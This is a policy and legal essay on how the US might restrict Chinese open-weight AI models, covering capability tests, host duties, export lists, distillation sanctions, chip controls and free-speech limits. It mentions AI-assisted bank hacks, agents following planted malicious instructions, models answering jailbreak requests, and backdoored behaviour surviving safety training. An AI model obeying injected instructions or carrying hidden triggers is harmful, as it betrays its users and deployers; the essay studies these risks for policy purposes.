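A pre-release test might not have helped either. V4.1-Flash is a lighter, cheaper kind of model than DeepSeek's flagship V4 Pro, which trailed the American frontier in CAISI's tests. It would probably have fallen below a threshold meant for the most dangerous models. Much of the danger came from combining an ordinary model with a tool built for attacks, and from weaknesses the banks had left open. Park reports that Korean regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130.

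But the attacker doesn't seem to have used a private copy of DeepSeek's weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike thought the requests probably went through a company that resells access to AI models. Whichever company ran the model, DeepSeek or the reseller, could in principle have detected the attack and cut it off.

This suggests a limit to Amodei's objection. It is convincing about businesses that use a model for their own work, but an inference service sells to strangers, some of whom may be criminals. Criminals also like the convenience of a hosted model, and those who pay for one depend on a business that can check identities, notice suspicious requests and close accounts.

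Even if every American service had screened its customers, the attacker in the Korean case could have kept using a reseller outside the US. The attacker was also using Grok, which shows that screening by American companies doesn't catch everything even when they control the model. A determined group could also rent machines and run the weights itself, and then no host would see its requests.

### Slower spread, records and safer deployers

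Duties on hosts could still slow the spread of a dangerous model, mainly if it were very large. Few criminals can assemble the hardware that K3 needs, and those who rent it leave payment records. The delay would be much shorter for smaller models, because a capable one may run on a few machines that anyone can buy. It would also shrink as developers found ways to compress large models.

Records would help investigators after an attack. CrowdStrike learned as much as it did about the Korean campaign partly because the attacker had left folders of files open on the internet, which investigators can't count on. A service required to keep logs for, say, six months could tell them which account sent the requests, how its owner paid and whether the same person had other targets. Those logs would also contain innocent customers' private data, so the law would need to limit who could see them and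 require services to delete them on time.

The duties would most help the businesses that use the models. Amodei's objection concerns deliberate attacks, but a lawful company can also do damage by accident, or become a victim because the AI agent in its own systems is easy to deceive. TechRepublic reports that in CAISI's test of DeepSeek's models, agents running on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as agents running on American reference models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A bank can reduce that risk by choosing another model or denying the agent access to payments, but only if it knows which model it has and how that model performed.

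Some companies would do this without a law, but Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley he expects many to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". He may be too pessimistic about large companies, which have security teams and customers who ask questions. A small software firm that gets its model from a supplier has less reason to investigate and less chance of finding out.

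DoorDash's answers suggest that a company could replace a failed model within days for most uses, but might need half a year where the model is deeply embedded. A sensible rule would therefore require businesses to cut off a failed model's access to sensitive systems at once, but give them longer to replace it.

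## Restrictions aimed at particular countries and companies

The government can also restrict a model because of who made it. Officials know where Moonshot is based, so they could act against Kimi K3 without testing it, setting a threshold or waiting for Moonshot to cooperate.

Some of these measures, such as the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek, restrict Americans' use of Chinese models. Others restrict Chinese developers' access to US chips and investment. Only the first kind can stop an American from downloading a model, though news reports often blur the difference.

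AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that as of November 2026 US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. This fairly describes the dispute over open-weight models, but the Commerce Department had put Zhipu, which develops such models, on an export blacklist in January 2025.

### Warnings and disclosure

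In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.ai). The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens of output from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' restrictions on Chinese users.

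The advisory isn't binding, so the agencies didn't have to meet any standard of proof. They mainly recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with cloud platforms.

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the White House's July accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't easily check this because the account records belong to American companies. Some of the details look careless. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone build on them. These slips don't refute the main accusation, but they would matter a lot if the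 government used the same evidence to impose penalties.

The agencies also call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train K2. A small set of excellent answers can be very useful late in training, so the accusation could be true and important, but the developers must also have done a great deal of their own work.

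American companies can defend themselves without trade law by using technical defences, which work against copiers from any country. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that editing past conversations had helped distillers extract the reasoning of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic restricted users' ability to do this in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on such defences.

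The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim is to embarrass companies into dropping the models, while avoiding a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

Derivative models would complicate such a rule. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, its news agency, that it uses a "substantially retrained" version of Alibaba's Qwen on its own infrastructure. A customer who read only that the company used Chinese AI might wrongly assume that it sent data to China. A neutral rule requiring every company to name its base models and say where they run would give the customer more information.

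### Bans on government use

Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in a database of AI laws, adds that the ban covers AI from companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence.

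The ban extends to contractors, and a similar provision applies to the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. The ban depends on whether a model comes from a covered developer and requires no evidence that the model is dangerous.

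Even a model's origin can be hard to establish. The law firm Freshfields compares the provision with the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment and advises contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. If a contractor's programmers used Cursor to write Pentagon software, the contractor would need to know that Cursor's Composer 2 model started as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. It would then have to decide whether a model that an American company had heavily retrained still counted as Chinese.

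The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the ban to all federal agencies. It covers the same four countries and requires a regularly updated list of banned products, according to CDO Magazine's *Lawmakers Unveil Bill to Ban Use of Foreign AI Tech* (2025). The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act'* describes exceptions for research, testing and national security. MeriTalk reports that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office for these exceptions.

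The bill had apparently not become law by September 2026, when Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Several states have narrower bans. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These orders mainly protect data, because the app sends users' messages to DeepSeek.

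Procurement bans are the easiest targeted restrictions to enforce, because the government controls its own purchases and can write terms into its contracts. They do not restrict most private users, such as Airbnb.

### Liability for hosting Chinese models

In 2025 the White House considered a much broader measure. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials dropped the idea, but in August 2026 Axios still counted it among the government's options.

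The host would bear the duty, but whether it applied would depend on the developer's nationality. After a breach, someone would presumably still have to prove that the model caused it. If an attacker tricked an AI agent running K3 into revealing a bank's files, the cause might be the model, the permissions the bank had given the agent or an unpatched server.

No host could honestly guarantee that a large model was secure, whoever made it, so cloud companies would probably stop offering Chinese models and the order would work much like a ban. The order could also make some businesses less safe. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. If those providers stopped offering the models, a company in Airbnb's position could download the same weights and run them itself, perhaps with less security expertise.

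### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department has broad powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Under a 2019 executive order, it can block a transaction that poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk if the technology was supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. "Transaction" includes using a product as well as buying it, so the order's wording could cover free downloads, though other laws may protect them.

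In June 2024, in a case that began in 2021, the department used these powers to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. It gave the company until 29 September to stop updating existing customers' copies. The department relied on Russia's legal power over Kaspersky and on the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer, and did not have to prove that the company had spied on anyone.

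The ban worked well because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Customers could legally keep their copies, but had little reason to. But downloaded weights keep working without contact with the developer, so a business that already had K3 could ignore a ban that bound only Moonshot. Commerce would also have to prohibit American companies from hosting or using the model.

In January 2025 the department applied the same powers to a whole class of products. Its connected-vehicle rule bans the import and sale of cars with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain communications hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that they have checked their suppliers. The department finished the rule less than a year after first asking for public comments, much faster than it had dealt with Kaspersky.

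That rule mostly exempts open-source software. An AI rule with the same exemption might therefore miss many of the models that worry officials. However, the exemption depends on published source code, so a model with open weights but private training code might not qualify.

The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025 and circulated them within the administration. Axios reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped the rules.

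### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee of several departments adds a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. The committee does not have to warn the company first. It added Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping China to modernise its military through AI research.

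Nineteen months later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, and Americans could download it because the listing restricts only the goods and information that Zhipu receives.

| Action | Does Zhipu's listing restrict it? |
|---|---|
| An American company sells Zhipu AI chips | Yes, it needs a licence |
| An engineer pastes an unpublished machine design into Zhipu's online service | Probably, because the design is technology sent to Zhipu |
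| An engineer downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it in Ohio | No, nothing goes to Zhipu |
| An American cloud company offers GLM-5.3 to customers | No, unless it sends Zhipu restricted software or technical information |
| An American customer pays Zhipu for access | Not the payment itself |

CAISI is part of the department that maintains the list, yet it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face for its own tests. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China point out that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model CAISI rated highest for hacking, came from a company on the list.

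Axios' July story described the Entity List as a way to "effectively cut off U.S. access" to Chinese models. Zhipu's case shows that a listing does not legally do this. A listing can still discourage American companies from using a model, because banks and corporate lawyers tend to avoid listed firms, but a programmer can download a free model file without consulting either.

Nobody can tell how good Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would have been with unrestricted access to American chips. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it also gave Zhipu a reason to learn to do without those chips. In January 2026, Zhipu announced an image model it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

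Zhou reports that by mid-October the department had not listed any Chinese developer for distillation. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get chips, but K3 would stay on Hugging Face.

### Penalties for distillation

Sanctions would go further than a listing, because they can stop Americans from paying a company or doing any other business with it. On 21 July, after K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

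Congress had started on a bill three months earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is about "model extraction attacks", which it defines as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to develop another model. The attacker must also have done at least one of the following:

- got around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions on access;
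- used false or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms of service that forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, from several accounts acting together, or from requests that coincide with another model's development schedule. Moonshot launched K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so if Moonshot had used Fable 5 heavily during those weeks, that would be evidence against it. But a software company using Fable 5 for ordinary programming might send a similar volume of requests, so officials should look for evidence beyond volume and timing.

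As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the attackers. The department would then publish their names for up to five years, and the president could block their property in the United States and their dealings with Americans. The bill would also require officials to consider adding attackers to the Entity List, but only for attacks that occur after the assessment is complete. Moonshot's alleged copying for K3 could therefore lead to sanctions but would not trigger the Entity List review.

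The bill isn't limited to China. A French company that broke OpenAI's terms to train a rival model would also count as an "entity of concern", but an American company that did the same would not.

On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The White House science office published a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill had not become law by early December.

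FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies avoid the effect of chip controls by copying an American model instead of training their own. Another article in Just Security proposes escalating penalties, starting with the Entity List, followed by sanctions and a Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in named Chinese companies. The Treasury list could hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, much more than a developer with private Chinese backers.

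In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects to using terms of service to define an attack. Companies write those terms, change them often and prohibit a lot of harmless behaviour. Under the bill, a company could expose more conduct to federal sanctions by editing its terms. Maldonado would instead require both fraudulent accounts and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, which is sensible given the slips in the September advisory.

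Sanctions for distillation punish developers for how they made a model, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. They could apply to a developer that copied a customer-service chatbot but not to one that independently built a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The threat of sanctions could still improve safety indirectly if distillation is the reason Chinese developers are only a few months behind US ones.

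### Chips and rented computing

Chip controls act earlier than any other tool because they limit which models a developer can train. They bind the companies that sell the chips or rent them out. To enforce them, officials need to know where the chips are and who uses them, but nothing about the resulting model.

The United States loosened one restriction on chip exports in 2026 and considered adding others. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began reviewing applications case by case. Exporters had to identify any remote users in certain countries (Mayer Brown, 2026). By August officials were drafting a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites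 sources who said Trump had approved action three times while his commerce secretary held it up.

A new rule took effect on 19 November, eight days after that story. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The rule controls the chips, which are physical goods, so the department avoids having to argue that remote use of a computer is an export.

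*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. That delay would be far longer than a 30-day review. The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, and Moonshot could reduce the damage by using Chinese chips or more efficient methods.

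Chip controls are a blunt way to make models safer, because they delay a translation model as much as one that writes exploits and do nothing about weights that are already public. Congress may still tighten the controls through the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October and a Senate committee had approved another. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls.

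### The dispute after Kimi K3

On 20 July, four days after K3's launch, Axios reported that the administration had considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025 and abandoned all of them. Besides the liability order and the supply-chain rules, officials had discussed adding several laboratories to the Entity List and issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the laboratories' models. Some of the officials who had resisted the measures, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and supporters of a ban had a new argument in K3.

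According to SiliconANGLE, officials soon distanced themselves from the report of a possible ban. They talked about theft instead. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July, and by the next day Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 27 July and threatened countermeasures (TechRepublic).

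American companies objected to a ban almost immediately. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter warning that foreign competitors would keep the access that American start-ups lost. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered Y Combinator's own network and open-weight models from every country, so it overstates how many American businesses a ban on Chinese models would affect.

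A letter from larger companies followed on 24 July. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised it and 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation as a common technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

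Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to people who use the models. OpenAI's signature is more telling, because the company mainly sells closed models and would gain if its Chinese competitors disappeared.

David Sacks claimed that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' anonymous sources said that these companies or their allies proposed a ban every few months. OpenAI's signature and Amodei's public opposition to a ban are evidence against these claims. OpenAI and Anthropic could still have lobbied for a ban in private, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

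The White House left open models out of its framework in August. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that officials were still considering a ban on Chinese open models at the end of that month. By November, Reuters was reporting on a plan for companies to post notices on their websites.

### Reasons to single out Chinese developers

A capability test covers a finished model, but a customer may also depend on what the developer does later. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) points out that Chinese developers have to obey Beijing's laws and content rules. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat. Even after an online service had passed every American test, the Chinese government could order the company to change it or hand over customers' data. The Commerce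 Department applied the same reasoning to Kaspersky.

For an online service, this is a good reason to consider the developer's nationality. The reason is much weaker when an American company has downloaded a model and runs it on its own servers, because the Chinese government can't read the data or alter the file. The remaining concern is that the weights already contain hidden behaviour. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 give some support to this concern, but they don't show that anyone intended the behaviour.

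The House committees worry most about dependence. They compare Chinese models with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The committees say that state funds and subsidised computing now help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and that researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of using cheap exports to make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology.

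The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from cell towers, and DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A company that has downloaded K3 also keeps it even if Moonshot stops publishing models. Companies would, however, depend on the developer for new versions. If American companies built their products around Qwen, and Alibaba later stopped releasing its models openly or changed the licence, those companies would have to pay, switch or fall behind.

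### Costs and ways around

Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer for a technology investor, argues in a piece for the Atlantic Council that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban that covered all derivatives would reach Composer 2 and Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen, but one that didn't would let a company rename a Chinese model, train it a little more and sell it as American.

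Developers can also change their nominal nationality by relocating. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The ICTS rules partly address this by covering ownership and control as well as location, but investigators then have to trace shareholders and find out who directs the company.

Restrictions would be hard to enforce against private use. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that companies can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure, which keeps their data in-house. This also makes it hard for a regulator to see which model they use. Criminals would not comply, but large companies probably would, because an employee or auditor might report them.

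A targeted rule would also not cover equally dangerous models from elsewhere. The American companies Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish open-weight models. If one of these models matched GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, a ban on Chinese models would not stop people from downloading it and removing its safeguards.

Some of the evidence against Chinese models supports testing all models rather than restricting those from particular countries. TechRepublic reports that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests in a government test of known tricks for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. The same test would also reveal weak safeguards in an American model.

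### Combining a test with checks on the developer

The government could use the same capability test for every model and add checks based on the developer's nationality only where it matters. A power company wanting to use a new version of GLM, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, would first look up its test result, as it would for an American model. Because Zhipu is subject to Chinese law, the power company would also have to run the weights on American servers, block them from sending data out and refuse automatic updates. Examiners could also test the model for hidden triggers. A restaurant using a small GLM model to answer questions about its menu would have none of these duties.

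The extra checks should also apply to models built from the original weights. Anthropic's researchers found that standard safety training didn't remove a hidden behaviour they had planted, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an American company's retraining has removed any hidden behaviour from a Chinese model. This would burden companies like Anysphere, but mainly when they sold to power companies, banks and government agencies.

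Amodei also supports both general and targeted measures. He would have every capable model tested, and he would aim chip controls and action against distillation mainly at China. None of these measures requires a ban on downloads.

The Manhattan Institute would rather compete with Chinese models than restrict them. It proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This might reduce dependence on China without taking anything away from American users. It would do less about hacking, since attackers could use capable American models too. The laboratories would also have to accept that competitors could learn from the weights.

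The table compares these approaches. It separates targeted limits on American use from targeted limits on what a developer receives, because Zhipu's case shows how different their effects can be.

| | Neutral test enforced through hosts | Targeted limits on American use | Targeted limits on the developer's supplies and money | Neutral test plus checks on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | A ban on hosting untested models above a threshold | Defence procurement ban; ICTS rules; liability for hosting Chinese models | Entity List; sanctions; chip controls | Extra conditions for Chinese models in power grids or banks |
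| Trigger | What the model can do | The developer's country, owner or name | The developer's location, conduct or military links | Capability, then the developer's links and the intended use |
| Proof required | A reliable test result | Origin and control; for ICTS rules, also an unacceptable risk | Reasonable cause for a listing; evidence of extraction under H.R. 8283; the chips' users for chip controls | A test result and evidence of origin |
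| Party bound | American hosts and business users | Agencies, contractors, hosts or users | Exporters, banks, investors and data centres | Hosts, and buyers in sensitive sectors |
| Speed | Weeks per model, once Congress has passed a law | Immediate for a named company; about a year or more for a new ICTS rule | A listing is quick, but its effect on new models may take months or years | Origin checks at once; test results after weeks |
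| Ways around | Foreign hosts; private copies; hiding ability from testers | Renamed derivatives; new headquarters; private copies | Resellers; Chinese chips; free downloads continue | Hidden ancestry; private copies |
| Risk it addresses best | Misuse and accidents with capable models from any country | Data exposure, state influence and dependence | Military use, copying and the pace of Chinese development | Dangerous capability everywhere, and state influence in sensitive uses |

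## Limits set by speech, sanctions and trade law

Under a simple *testing rule*, Congress would forbid anyone to release or host a model above a capability threshold until an approved examiner had tested it. Under a simple *hosting ban*, American companies could not host any model made by a Chinese developer. American courts have never ruled on either kind of law.

The testing rule's main legal weakness is that it makes people wait for official permission to publish. For the hosting ban, the government has to justify singling out China, and a president who imposed the ban without Congress would face an old exemption for information. The legality of both measures depends partly on whether model weights are speech. No American court appears to have decided that question, so lawyers argue from cases about encryption, printable guns and TikTok.

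### Whether weights are speech

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed an export licence to publish it. Under later rules, posting such a program on the internet counted as exporting it. He sued and won in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

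The court distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, but gave no opinion on object code.

People often cite *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* for the slogan "code is speech", but the Ninth Circuit's opinion isn't binding. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before that panel ruled.

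In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law in its region, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The case concerned an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. A year later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that even object code can be speech between programmers. It still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

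The newest ruling gives programmers less protection than earlier ones. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. To decide whether code is covered, judges must look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. The company lost because its complaint hadn't explained what its files did.

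Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to count as speech, and says the appeals courts are split on the question. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices asked it to. The state filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By early December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

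Weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't read a model's weights and has to run or analyse them with other software. He concludes that they mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the strictest judicial review.

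Rozenshtein seems right about the file itself. But under the Third Circuit's test, much would depend on who sued. A university group that publishes weights so that colleagues can study how a model handles political questions is communicating something to other researchers, so it would have a stronger claim than an inference company that runs the same file to write billing software.

Rozenshtein also accepts that people may have a right to *use* a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because the disc contains object code. He thinks this right rarely matters for weights, because most people use models through the cloud. But a hosting ban would restrict cloud access too, leaving Americans without their own computing cluster able to reach K3 only through Moonshot or another foreign service. It would therefore raise the question of users' rights more directly than a limit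 on downloads would.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

The best-known ruling on AI output came in May 2025, in a lawsuit by a mother who blamed Character Technologies for the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida declined to hold at that stage of the case that the output was protected speech, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. That title suggests a broader decision, and Mintz (2025) reported that Conway had ruled that AI output is not protected speech.

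*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that the parties later agreed to settle, so a higher court is unlikely to resolve the point in that case. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), TechFreedom considers the answer obvious because a chatbot produces words and words are expressive. That reasoning is persuasive for an essay or an argument, but less so for a working exploit, which the Third Circuit would probably treat as functional code.

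### Who could object

Moonshot operates in Beijing, so it couldn't invoke the First Amendment itself. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and repeated the point in its TikTok decision.

The First Amendment does protect Americans who want to receive publications from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from other countries until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Post Office had held a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Beijing magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, a New York writer. The Court reasoned that making people ask the government for such mail would discourage them from reading it.

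If a model's weights or answers are speech, a law that made Americans register before downloading a Chinese model would look a lot like the one struck down in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), which made people return a card to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The government would reply to this analogy that a model, unlike a magazine, can be used to hack a bank.

The two cases also mean that, even under a neutral rule, Anthropic could challenge a testing requirement on its own behalf, while Moonshot would have to hope that an American host, researcher or customer sued.

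### Waiting for permission

Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official approves. If model weights are speech, the testing rule would be a prior restraint. Applying it equally to models from every country wouldn't help, because the objection is to officials' power to decide what anyone may publish.

Such a rule can survive if it has strong safeguards. The Supreme Court set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Ninth Circuit applied them to the encryption rules and also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion. The table compares the encryption rules with the June 2026 review, assuming Congress made the review compulsory and changed nothing else.

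| What courts look for | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* | The June review, if compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed time limit | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the president | Up to 30 days |
| Prompt review by a court | None | Congress would have to add it |
| The government goes to court and proves its case | No; the author had to obtain a licence | No; Congress would have to add it |
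| Clear limits on officials' discretion | Whether an export was "consistent with" security and foreign policy | A classified threshold |

Some features that look weak as safety policy would make the review easier to defend in court. For example, OpenAI's proposal would let a release go ahead when the examiners miss their deadline, as the first safeguard requires. Hassabis's plan to require models to pass the test before entering the market would face the strongest objection.

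The secret threshold could be the hardest feature to defend, since a developer can't easily contest a test it hasn't seen. In the TikTok case, the government submitted classified evidence, and the justices decided without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Examiners could keep the test questions private and still publish the kinds of attack they test for and the score that triggers a delay.

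The government could reply that the testing rule is a general safety law, like a building permit requirement, which newspapers have to obey along with everyone else. The Ninth Circuit rejected that comparison for encryption because the licensing rules applied directly to something people used for expression. The government's better reply is that the rule targets what a model can do. Courts would then probably apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. A test of whether a model can build working exploits fits that standard quite well, but a test of its political opinions would not.

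Even a good statute would be hard to enforce against weights that are already public. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications printed similar information. If GLM-5.3 were available from a repository in China, an American host could argue that having to wait before offering the model no longer prevented anything. The government could reasonably answer that fewer people can run a huge model without a host.

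### Singling out Chinese models

The strongest precedent for a hosting ban is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). A 2024 law barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted that the government had an important interest in stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

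That reasoning fits Moonshot's own online service, which receives whatever its customers type, but it fits hosted weights poorly because K3 can run on American servers with no connection to Moonshot. A hosting ban would therefore forbid roughly the separation that Congress demanded between TikTok's American operation and its Chinese parent.

The justices also gave weight to the fact that a sale would lift the ban. A hosting ban has no equivalent condition, since Moonshot would still have trained K3 even if it sold the model. Before Congress acted, officials had spent years negotiating with ByteDance over other remedies. They have no such record with Moonshot, and challengers would point to less drastic options, such as testing the weights or requiring hosts to run them on isolated servers. The Court called its holding inherently narrow and said that a law aimed at anyone else would need a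 separate inquiry.

Officials' public statements could also make a ban harder to defend in court. In July, a State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives, censor dissent" (reproduced in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*). If Congress banned the models for that reason, the ban would be based on content and would face *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. In the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch addressed the content issue directly, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the TikTok law over data collection alone.

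Hacking and hidden behaviour are better reasons for a ban on Chinese models, because they have nothing to do with a model's opinions. But they make its breadth harder to justify, since it would cover harmless Chinese models and leave out dangerous American ones.

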